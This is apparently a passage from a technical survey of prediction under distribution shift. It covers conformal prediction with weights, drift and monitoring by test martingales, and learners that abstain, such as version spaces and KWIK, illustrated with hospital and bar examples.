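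These results concern particular designs and extreme inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. For such inputs, Hein and colleagues also propose a training method that enforces low confidence far from the data. They found it surprisingly effective, and test error on the original task was about the same as under standard training. Better training can correct the false confidence, but the network still cannot determine which of two equally possible answers is right, so abstaining remains the sensible response in the new region.

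### Counting the errors without labels

Suppose the hospital only wants to know how many errors there are, not prevent them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, asked when developers can work out a classifier's accuracy in use from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. They showed that even with perfect knowledge of the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ and the new input distribution $Q(x)$, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $Q(y\mid x)$. If two remain, some classifier has different accuracies under them. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier.

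Garg and colleagues illustrate this by comparing covariate shift with label shift, in which the proportions of the answers change but the mix of inputs for each answer stays the same. Suppose half the patients in the training data are ill, and a medical test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Software that calls a patient ill whenever the test is positive is wrong for 20% of these patients. At first 60% of tests are positive, but later 84% are.

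| | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often ill and healthy patients test positive | How often patients with each test result are ill |
| Share of patients who are ill | 90% | 65% |
| Error rate of the software | 12% | 23% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the two columns, but the software has improved in one and got worse in the other. A method that uses only these data must give the same error rate for both, so if it is correct under label shift, it is wrong under covariate shift.

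Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method. If a classifier is right on 94% of held-out familiar cases, they find the confidence level that 94% of those cases exceed. They then use the share of new cases that exceed the same level as their estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the new data. In their experiments on image and language data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also state that the method must fail on some shifts, so these results are good evidence about shifts like those tested but do not guarantee that it works on all shifts.

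### Hume's problem and the free lunch

The two-worlds argument is a small piece of mathematics related to the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Justifying this assumption by past success would be circular, because treating past success as a guide to the future already relies on it.

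Machine learning has its own version in the no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. They show that when all labellings of the unseen inputs count equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on those inputs. For example, three unseen inputs with two possible answers for each have eight possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three inputs right under one labelling, two under three, one under three and none under one, so it averages one and a half correct answers.

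Critics often object, with good reason, that this average gives most of its weight to patternless worlds that nobody takes seriously. The objection doesn't affect the two-worlds proof, which needs only two worlds that the guarantee is supposed to cover. Both can be orderly, such as one where everyone with these signs needs a bed and one where nobody with them does.

Learning theory can prove guarantees even if no learner is better than any other across all worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald set out to explain why in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains, a standard learning algorithm takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. For any class of the right form, theory can guarantee that the algorithm does well relative to that class. The no-free-lunch theorems apply after someone has fixed the class,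 which leaves a procedure that takes only data, and every such procedure does badly in some situations. The algorithm's justification is therefore relative to a model, and no class has a justification that would hold in every world.

This reply explains why the guarantees are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. It does not solve Hume's problem of induction, because the choice of class still needs a justification from outside the theorem. The same is true of conformal prediction. Its guarantees are proved under the assumption of exchangeability, but whether next year's patients are exchangeable with last year's is an empirical question about the hospitals.

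### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that both worlds are possible, so a guarantee can escape it by limiting the change. Suppose the rule linking input to answer stays fixed and no kind of input becomes more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in training. Every error then also becomes at most $k$ times as common, which gives

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le k\,\mathrm{err}_P(h).$$

If $k=5$, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 5%, and the software need not abstain. The lung scans violate this condition for every $k$, because the new signs had probability zero in training. Developers could also get a guarantee by excluding one of the two worlds from the hypothesis class, if they have good grounds for doing so.

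The proof also assumes that nobody reveals the right answers for the new cases. Once the hospital learns what happened to one patient with the new signs, the software can tell the two simple worlds apart. More complicated worlds may take many answers to tell apart. The answers also come too late for the first patients, so methods that rely on feedback usually guarantee a low error rate only in the long run.

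The limit $p\le2\varepsilon$ applies only to new cases. Software that answers every older kind of scan and abstains on every scan with the new signs can meet a strict error limit in both worlds without any false abstentions. A guarantee that penalizes abstention only on familiar cases is therefore still possible, although Fang and colleagues show that familiar examples alone may not be enough to tell familiar cases from new ones.

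Kalai and Kanade point out that a learner that abstains whenever the training data leave the answer open may abstain on every case, even when nothing has changed. For example, if the hypothesis class allows one exceptional input anywhere, every input not yet seen might be the exception. They instead give the learner the unlabelled new cases as well, and have it choose its abstentions to minimise the worst total loss under any rule in the class that fits the training data. Each abstention adds a fixed penalty to the loss, on familiar and new cases alike, and the upper bound they can guarantee on the total loss rises with the distance between $P$ and $Q$.

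## Which limits on the change restore a guarantee, and can they be checked?

A limit on how much more common any kind of input can become also protects coverage, if the rule linking input to answer stays the same. If no kind of input can become more than five times as common, developers who want 90% coverage can calibrate for 98%, because a miss rate of 2% can rise to at most 10%. This works for every change within the limit, but the prediction sets are much larger than most of those changes require. Developers with more information about the change can make the sets smaller, provided that information is correct.

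### Known changes in the inputs

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the standard method for covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It requires the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{dQ_X}{dP_X}(x),$$

which is the factor by which inputs like $x$ have become more common. The developers give each calibration score a weight proportional to the ratio at its input. They weight the new case in the same way and, since they don't know its score, treat the score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$ of the total.

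Split conformal prediction works because the new case is equally likely to have any rank. Under covariate shift that is false, but we can calculate the correct probabilities. Suppose we have two cases, $a$ and $b$, and know that one is old and one is new, but not which. The probability that $a$ is the new one is proportional to $Q(a)P(b)$, and the probability that $b$ is the new one is proportional to $P(a)Q(b)$. The rule linking inputs to answers multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Dividing by $P(a)P(b)$ gives odds of $w(a)$ to $w(b)$, where $w = Q/P$. The same calculation for $n+1$ cases gives each case a probability proportional to its value of $w$, so the new score exceeds the weighted threshold with probability at most $\alpha$.

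In the earlier hospital example, coverage fell to 54.4% when the small group grew from 10% of patients to 90%. The ratio is 9 for the small group and 1/9 for the large one. Among 1,000 calibration patients, the 100 in the small group therefore have a total weight of 900, and the other 900 have a total weight of 100. These weights match the new intake and bring coverage back to at least 90%.

The drawback is that the threshold now depends mostly on 100 patients. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for this loss, the effective sample size:

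$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the 1,000 patients are equivalent to about 123 equally weighted ones. Some theorems give weaker guarantees because they use the largest ratio anywhere. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region becomes about 21 times as common and everything else hardly changes. Scaling a bound by the largest ratio amounts to making the calibration set about 21 times smaller, whereas the rule of thumb makes it only about a sixth smaller.

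The method also abstains, in effect, when the new case alone has more than a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, because the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every answer. With the weights above and $\alpha=0.1$, this happens to any input whose ratio is above 111. The lung scans with signs that never appeared before 2019 have no finite ratio, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, though returning every answer would be natural.

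In practice the developers have to estimate the ratio. They can do this by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its odds into ratios, which requires only unlabelled data. They can then check on further inputs whether the reweighted old inputs look like the new ones, but this doesn't test whether the rule linking inputs to answers has stayed the same.

### Changes in the proportions of groups or answers

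Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same method handles label shift, with weights $Q(y)/P(y)$ that depend on the answer instead of the input. Assuming label shift can lead to very different weights than assuming covariate shift. In the earlier medical test example, label shift implies that the share of ill patients rose from 50% to 90%, so the weights are 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. Under covariate shift, the weights are 1.4 for positive tests and 0.4 for negative ones.

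Sometimes the population consists of several groups whose proportions change while nothing changes within them:

$$Q=\sum_{k}\lambda_k P_k .$$

If the system knows each patient's group, it can use a separate threshold for each. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, consider a system that has to guess the group. They train a second classifier that gives each new input a probability $\hat\lambda_k$ of belonging to group $k$. If $m_k(q)$ of the group's $n_k$ calibration scores are at most $q$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

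$$\sum_k \hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Coverage provably holds when the group classifier is perfect, and also under weaker conditions. Under the weakest, the system averages $\hat\lambda$ over the whole batch of new inputs, and the classifier only has to be right on average in every mixture that the guarantee covers. If 70% of new patients come from one group, the classifier's average probability for that group must be 70%, but it can be wrong about many individual patients.

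This is still a strong requirement, because the correct probabilities depend on the mixture. A scan that is equally typical of both hospital groups has a 10% chance of coming from the initially smaller group under the old intake and a 90% chance under the new one. A classifier trained on the old intake will therefore underestimate the chance that a scan comes from the group that has grown, unless the scans clearly show which group they came from. Wang and colleagues consider the assumption easy to satisfy, citing a study in which well-trained models tended to be fairly well calibrated across groups. That result cannot establish whether a particular classifier's probabilities will be correct for a new mixture.

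A more cautious option is to use the hardest group's threshold for everyone. This gives at least 90% coverage in every mixture without a group classifier, but patients in the easier groups get larger sets than they need.

### A new distribution close to the old one

Developers may have no idea which inputs will become more common but still expect the overall change to be small. One way to measure its size is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

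$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| .$$

A miss is an event, so if the distance is at most 0.05, the miss rate rises by at most five percentage points, and calibrating for 95% coverage guarantees at least 90%. If the distance could be 0.10, the developers would have to calibrate for 100% to guarantee 90%, which means returning every possible answer. The distance is between joint distributions of inputs and answers, so the guarantee also covers small concept shifts.

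*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets with almost exactly the right coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the training population. It measures distance by an $f$-divergence, $E_P[f(dQ/dP)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Total variation is one example, with $f(t)=|t-1|/2$. Someone has to decide how large a shift to allow for, and the paper treats estimating its size as an essential part of the method. Past shifts can inform the estimate, but the next one may be larger.

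Total variation is hard to estimate from samples. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores. For single numbers, this distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The paper proves that the coverage gap, averaged over all $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is at most this distance times the highest density of the calibration scores.

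The coverage gap can be small on average over $\alpha$ but large at a particular $\alpha$. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the change moves every score between 0.8 and 0.9 up by 0.1. The average gap is one percentage point, but coverage at the 90% level falls to 80%. Correia and Louizos also give bounds for a single $\alpha$, though they found them less useful for adjusting the weights.

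Their most practical idea is a bound that needs no new labels. A classifier can score every possible answer to a new input, and the correct answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits where the curve of true scores can lie, and the method chooses calibration weights that make the resulting bound on the gap as small as possible. But if the classifier is very confident on every new scan, the lowest score is close to 0 and the highest close to 1, so the bound is close to 100 percentage points, as we would expect from the two-worlds argument. Correia and Louizos also try a narrower range, using random answers and answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. This range usually contained the true curve in their experiments, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

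### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

When cases arrive in order, recent ones are usually the best guide to the next. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, distinguish dependence between successive cases from change in their distribution. If the distribution is stable and the influence of past cases fades quickly, ordinary split conformal prediction remains approximately valid. Change in the distribution does more damage. In their example, a website's daily traffic triples permanently on 1 December after a viral video, which makes a threshold based on January to November useless.

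Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give old cases less weight and bound the coverage that can still be lost. The developers choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. The new case has weight 1, and dividing by the total gives $\tilde w_i=w_i/(1+\sum_j w_j)$. As before, the threshold comes from the weighted scores, with the new score treated as infinite. Let $S$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores, and let $S^i$ be the same list after the new score and the $i$-th score change places. Then

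$$P(\text{miss})\ \le\ \alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S,S^i).$$

The proof resembles the one for exchangeable data.

1. In any list of scores, call a position "high" if its score exceeds the weighted threshold of that whole list. By the definition of the threshold, the high positions have a total weight of at most $\alpha$.
2. Pick a position at random, with probability equal to its weight, and swap its score with the new one. This happens only in the proof.
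3. If the prediction set misses the right answer, the chosen position is high after the swap. The new score exceeded a threshold computed with infinity in the last position. The swap replaces that infinity with an ordinary calibration score, and since no position has more weight than the last one, the threshold does not rise.
4. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum, over all positions, of the weight $\tilde w_i$ times the probability that position $i$ is high in $S^i$. If we could replace each $S^i$ by $S$, the sum would be at most $\alpha$ by step 1. Each replacement changes the probability by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S,S^i)$, which gives the bound.

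If the data are exchangeable, every swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so no coverage is lost whatever the weights. Barber and colleagues point out that weighting by density ratios lacks this property, since wrong ratios can make coverage fall short even when the distribution has not changed. If the cases are independent, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S,S^i)$ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case, because a swap moves two cases.

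Now suppose the distribution changed abruptly $k$ cases ago, and the weights decay with age as $\rho, \rho^2, \rho^3$ and so on. Swapping the new case with any of the latest $k$ changes nothing. For the older cases the distance may be as large as 1, so the lost coverage is at most

$$\frac{\rho^{k+1}+\dots+\rho^{n}}{1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{n}}\ \le\ \rho^{k}.$$

With $\rho=0.99$ and $k=300$, the loss in coverage is at most about 0.05, so a 90% target still gives at least 85%. But the website produces only one case a day, so 300 cases take nearly ten months. Thirty days after the video, the loss could be as large as 0.74, so the theorem guarantees only 16% coverage.

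Faster forgetting shortens the recovery but leaves less data. If the distribution drifts by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation from one case to the next, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. The last column of the table uses $\epsilon=0.0001$.

| Decay $\rho$ | Effective sample size | New cases until the bound on the loss is below 5 points | Bound on the loss under steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
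| 0.999 | about 2,000 | 2,995 | 20 points |
| 0.99 | about 200 | 299 | 2 points |
| 0.95 | about 39 | 59 | 0.4 points |

At $\rho=0.9$, the new case alone has more than a tenth of the total weight, so with a 90% target every prediction set contains every possible answer.

Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with two abrupt changes and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of cases on average. Giving older cases less weight, with a decay of $\rho=0.99$, raised this to 88.4% and made the intervals 14% wider. When the researchers also refitted the model with more weight on recent cases, coverage was 90.6% and the intervals were about 30% narrower than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the model's predictions had improved. On Australian electricity data from the 1990s, the three methods covered 85.2%, 89.0% and 89.3%. After the researchers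 shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, all three came close to 90%. All these results depend on the method receiving each correct answer before it predicts the next case.

The distances in the bound are unknown in practice. Barber and colleagues say that rough knowledge, for example that the drift is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. It isn't enough to calculate the remaining loss, and they leave open whether the data themselves can show when that loss is likely to be large.

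The model needs recent data for the same reason as the threshold. Suppose we estimate an error rate from the latest $r$ cases while the true rate drifts by at most $\Delta$ per case. The random error is at most about $1/(2\sqrt r)$ and the error from outdated cases at most about $r\Delta/2$. Their sum is smallest when

$$r=(2\Delta)^{-2/3}.$$

For $\Delta=0.0005$, the best window is 100 cases and the total error is 0.075. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is 400 cases and the error is half as large. The error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, and collecting more old data does not reduce it.

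We had to know $\Delta$ to choose this window. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes that requirement when the observations are independent. Its algorithm adapts to the data and learns with almost the same error as one given the size of the drift in advance. The guarantee covers the distribution at the latest step, so it still would not hold for the next step if the distribution jumped.

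### A few new answers, or none

A small labelled sample from the new population makes many of these assumptions unnecessary. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split such a sample in two. They use one half to train an "audit model", which predicts whether the old model's answer is right, and the other half for calibration. With two possible answers, if the old model predicts "admit" and the audit model estimates a 30% chance that this is right, the method assigns 30% to "admit" and 70% to "send home". It then applies ordinary conformal prediction to these probabilities.

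Average coverage is guaranteed after any shift, however large, because the calibration half is exchangeable with the cases to come. Split conformal prediction on the new sample would have the same guarantee without an audit model. The audit model's purpose is to make the sets larger where the old model fails and smaller where it still works. In another version of the method, Zhou and colleagues group cases by the audit model's output and guarantee coverage within each group. If we group cases instead by the old model's true reliability, which the audit model only estimates, the loss in a group is at most

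$$(1+\alpha)\,\frac{P(\text{wrong group})}{P(\text{group})}.$$

For example, if the unreliable group contains 20% of cases and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, a 90% target guarantees 79% coverage in the unreliable group. The method's drawback is that developers must label cases, and must do so again after the next shift. A clinic that labels 200 scans has 100 left for calibration, so its long-run coverage can easily be three points above or below the target.

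Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, try to manage with no new labels at all. They let the classifier label the new inputs itself and calibrate on those "pseudo-labels". They assume that the frequencies of the answers stay the same, that the inputs belonging to each answer move by at most a distance $r$, and that the classifier's margin, the lead of the right answer's score over its nearest rival, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Coverage is then at least

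$$1-\alpha-\ell-Lr,$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of the classifier's loss on the original data that also penalises narrow margins. With an 80% target, $\ell=0.1$ and $Lr=0.2$, the guarantee is 50%.

The simple version works badly because the classifier's chosen answer always has the lowest score, which makes the threshold too low. Apart from ties, each set then contains at most one answer, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random answer wherever the classifier is unsure, which raises the threshold. They use labelled data from the original distribution to set the cutoff for "unsure". They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs in 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), after changing the images' appearance and adding noise. The target coverage was 80%, and the figures in brackets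 are average set sizes.

| Data and noise level | Old threshold | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels, random where unsure | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |

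The randomised version improves greatly on the old threshold. But it fell far short of the target on the noisiest digits and landed well above it on the mildly altered CIFAR-100 photographs, where its sets were more than twice as large as necessary. A user without labels could not have told which had happened.

### Betting against the assumption

If correct answers keep arriving, developers can test exchangeability while the system is in use. They compute a conformal p-value for each new case. This is the share of all scores so far, including the new case's, that are at least as high as the new case's score, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low values mean the system is doing worse than it used to.

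A test martingale turns this into a running measure of evidence. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value at fair odds. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by $1.5-p$, so a p-value of 0.05 increases it by 45% and a p-value of 0.95 reduces it by 45%. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1 and the gambler has no way to make money on average. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the probability that the wealth $M_t$ ever becomes large by luck:

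$$P(M_t\ge c \text{ for some } t)\le \frac1c .$$

This holds because a gambler who stops on reaching $c$ has an expected wealth of at least $c$ times the probability of getting there, and a fair game cannot raise expected wealth above 1. An alarm set at $c=100$ therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the developers check the result after every case for years.

In the hospital example, the change of intake raised the share of p-values below 0.1 from 10% to 45.6%. If the p-values are otherwise evenly spread, the bet above multiplies the wealth by about 1.13 per patient in the long run. The wealth reaches 100 after about 39 patients, and the prediction sets miss the right referral for about 18 of them, compared with the usual four. A gambler who knew the new distribution exactly and placed the best possible bet would still need about 11 patients, and the sets would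 miss the right referral for about five of them.

The delay also depends on what happened before the change. If the gambler had made the same bet on 100 patients during the quiet period, the wealth would typically have fallen to about 0.01, and the alarm would take another 38 patients. Practical methods therefore spread the wealth over several bets, including not betting at all, or restart the count regularly. Restarting weakens the guarantee because false alarms will eventually happen, but developers can still set a minimum average time until the first one.

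A test of exchangeability also reacts to harmless changes, such as an influx of easy cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore these. They track the error rate itself, using confidence intervals that hold at all times simultaneously, and raise an alarm only when performance has worsened substantially. One quantity they track is the running risk, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines as the average risk over all time steps so far. This average responds slowly after a long good record. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 25% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 333 cases to reach 10%, even without any allowance for chance. For a monitor designed to detect a change-point, Shekhar and Ramdas show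 in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) that the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in risk, so smaller increases take longer to detect.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, combine monitoring with weighted conformal prediction. Their main martingale bets against the claim that the rule linking inputs to answers is unchanged and that the estimated density ratio is right. Another martingale watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system starts estimating density ratios and reweighting its calibration data. The two together suggest a diagnosis:

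| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, corrected by reweighting |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

A covariate shift and a concept shift that happen together can produce the pattern in the middle row, so the diagnosis is not certain.

Prinster and colleagues tested detection on three datasets with a concept shift, allowing a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On medical-expenditure data, the average delay was 116 cases for their method and 537 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The delays were 190 and 603 cases on bicycle-hire data, and 173 and 803 on superconductor data. When both methods were set to limit only the frequency of false alarms, the differences were much smaller, and there was almost no difference on the bicycle data.

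The first four versions of the paper had an error in the theorem behind these monitors. The weighted p-values in the sequence are independent only under an additional condition, that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The researchers found the error while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review their theory, and they report a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds for the covariate-shift claim that WATCH tests, so the error does not affect the experimental results.

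### What a monitor cannot see in time

An input monitor doesn't need correct answers, which is a great advantage when these arrive late. But a pure concept shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so any rule based on inputs alone raises an alarm with the same probability as if nothing had changed. If the developers have limited the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the chance of ever detecting a pure concept shift is also at most 1%. Developers can detect such a change only from the correct answers, which show that the system has been getting cases wrong.

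Late answers add to the damage. Suppose the clinic sees 20 patients a day and learns each patient's correct referral after 30 days. If a concept shift raises the miss rate to 45.6%, as the change of intake did, 600 patients pass through before the first relevant answer arrives and the gambler can start to win. The system misses the right referral for about 274 of them.

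## Can a system say "I don't know" exactly when the evidence leaves the answer open?

Developers can allow any change in the inputs if they limit the rules that might link inputs to answers. In the two-worlds argument, the lung scans were ambiguous because "everyone with these signs needs a bed" and "nobody with them does" both fitted the older data. A system can keep track of every rule that fits the data, answer when those rules agree on an input, and abstain when they don't.

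Researchers call this list the version space. For a hypothesis class $H$ and a set $S$ of labelled examples, it is

$$V=\{h\in H : h(x)=y \text{ for every } (x,y)\in S\}.$$

If the true rule is in $H$ and every label is correct, no example can eliminate the true rule, so it is always among the surviving rules. When they all agree, their answer is therefore right. This argument involves no probabilities, so it holds for new hospitals, gradual drift and inputs chosen by an adversary. It holds only if the true rule stays the same, so it covers covariate shifts of any size but not concept shifts.

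No system can do better with the same information, because the two-worlds argument applies wherever surviving rules give different answers. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) use this argument to show that the largest set of inputs on which any learner can guarantee its answers is the set where all rules in the version space give the same answer.

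*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) describes an early learner of this kind. Rivest and Sloan call a learner "reliable" if its "yes" and "no" are never wrong. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require that, with high probability, the program abstains on only a small share of cases from the training distribution. Their example is the American tax rule for who counts as a dependant. A teacher breaks the rule into simple parts, such as "under 19 or in college", and for each part the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. The finished program can output "I don't know" for a taxpayer's great-great-great-granddaughter instead of misclassifying her.

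### Knows what it knows

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting, and its actions affect which inputs it receives next. This makes it a poor assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework, KWIK, that does not rely on that assumption.

1. An adversary picks the true rule $h^*$ from $H$ and then picks the inputs one by one.
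2. For each input $x$, the learner answers or abstains.
3. If an answer differs from $h^*(x)$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the whole run counts as a failure. The probability of failure must be at most $\delta$.
4. After each abstention, the learner observes the correct answer, possibly with noise.
5. The number of abstentions in a run must stay within a bound $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$, however long the run lasts.

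In a longer article with the same title, Li, Littman and colleagues (2011) demonstrated applications to reinforcement learning.

For a finite class and noise-free answers, the unanimity rule, which Li, Littman and Walsh call the enumeration algorithm, meets these conditions without making any errors. It abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so each correct answer it then receives eliminates at least one of them. The true rule is never eliminated, so the algorithm abstains at most $|H|-1$ times.

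They illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight on every visit unless a second patron is there to prevent it. The owner knows this pattern but not who the two people are. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possibilities. In the table, "Ann/Ben" means that Ann starts fights and Ben prevents them, which we assume is the truth.

| Evening | Present | Surviving pairs that predict a fight | Output | Outcome | Pairs left afterwards |
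|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Cal | Ann/Ben, Cal/Ben | "I don't know" | Fight | Ann/Ben, Cal/Ben |
| 2 | Ann, Ben | None | No fight | No fight | Ann/Ben, Cal/Ben |
| 3 | Ann | Ann/Ben | "I don't know" | Fight | Ann/Ben |
| 4 | Ben, Cal | None | No fight | No fight | Ann/Ben |

On the second evening, the system correctly predicts the outcome for a group it has never seen, even though it has not yet identified who starts the fights. It abstains twice in this example. In the worst order of evenings, it would abstain four times, one fewer than the bound allows. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the system abstains at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

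Some infinite classes are also manageable. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $d$ measurements with unknown weights. If the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) give 3 and 1, then (0, 1, 1) must give 2, whatever the weights are. The system can answer whenever a new input is a linear combination of earlier ones, so it abstains at most $d$ times, however far the new inputs lie from the old. Noise makes this more expensive. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, the learner needs

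$$B(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

abstentions, which is 738 for an error of at most five percentage points with 95% probability.

### How many abstentions an adversary can force

Suppose patients need treatment when a blood reading reaches some unknown cut-off between 0 and 100. If a patient at 40 did not need it and a patient at 60 did, the system can answer for every reading up to 40 and from 60 upwards. It must abstain on readings in between, such as 50. Learning the right answer at 50 narrows this gap but does not close it, so an adversary can keep sending readings that fall inside it and force an unlimited number of abstentions. If only $n$ cut-offs are possible, the adversary can present readings in order from one end so that each correct answer rules out only one cut-off, which forces $n-1$ abstentions.

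Yet this class is about as simple as a class can be by the usual measure, the VC dimension. The class of cut-offs has VC dimension 1 because its rules can label a single reading either way but cannot label two readings in every possible combination. For example, no cut-off leads to treatment at 40 but not at 60.

The VC dimension concerns a set of inputs fixed in advance, but an adversary can choose each input after seeing the previous answers. The Littlestone dimension allows for this by replacing the set with a binary tree. Each node is an input, and its two branches are the possible answers, which may lead to different next inputs. The dimension is the greatest depth of a complete tree in which every path is consistent with at least one rule in the class. For the blood test, we can put 50 at the top, followed by 25 if the patient at 50 needs treatment and 75 if not. Each of the four paths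 is consistent with some cut-off. We can keep halving the intervals forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, explain why the Littlestone dimension determines how many mistakes a deterministic learner that must always answer can be forced to make on arbitrary sequences. An adversary can force one mistake per level by following the tree downwards and always taking the branch opposite to the learner's answer. If the dimension is a finite $d$, the learner can also limit its mistakes to $d$. For each input, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the rules that would survive under each answer, and gives the answer with the larger dimension. The two dimensions cannot both equal $d$, because joining their trees under the new input would make a tree of depth $d+1$. Every mistake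 therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

A learner that abstains could guess instead, so any limit on its abstentions also limits the mistakes of a learner that always answers. An infinite Littlestone dimension therefore rules out any limit on abstentions, but a finite one does not ensure a limit. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives the example of a class in which exactly one of $2^n$ inputs has the answer "yes". Its Littlestone dimension is 1, because a learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, which reveals the special input. A learner allowed no mistakes must abstain on every new input until the "yes" turns up, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions for $n=20$.

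These two examples cover everything that can go wrong. For yes-or-no rules, the eluder dimension is the length $m$ of the longest list of inputs such that, for each $i$, some rule in the class agrees with the true rule on $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$ but not on $x_i$. This is exactly the condition for the unanimity rule to abstain $m$ times in a row. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves that the eluder dimension is finite if and only if the star number and the threshold dimension both are. The star number is roughly the number of one-exception rules that fit inside the class, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The threshold dimension is roughly the number of cut-off rules that fit, and it is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is.

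All these counts treat every abstention as a cost, even one on a wholly unfamiliar input.

### Permitting a few mistakes

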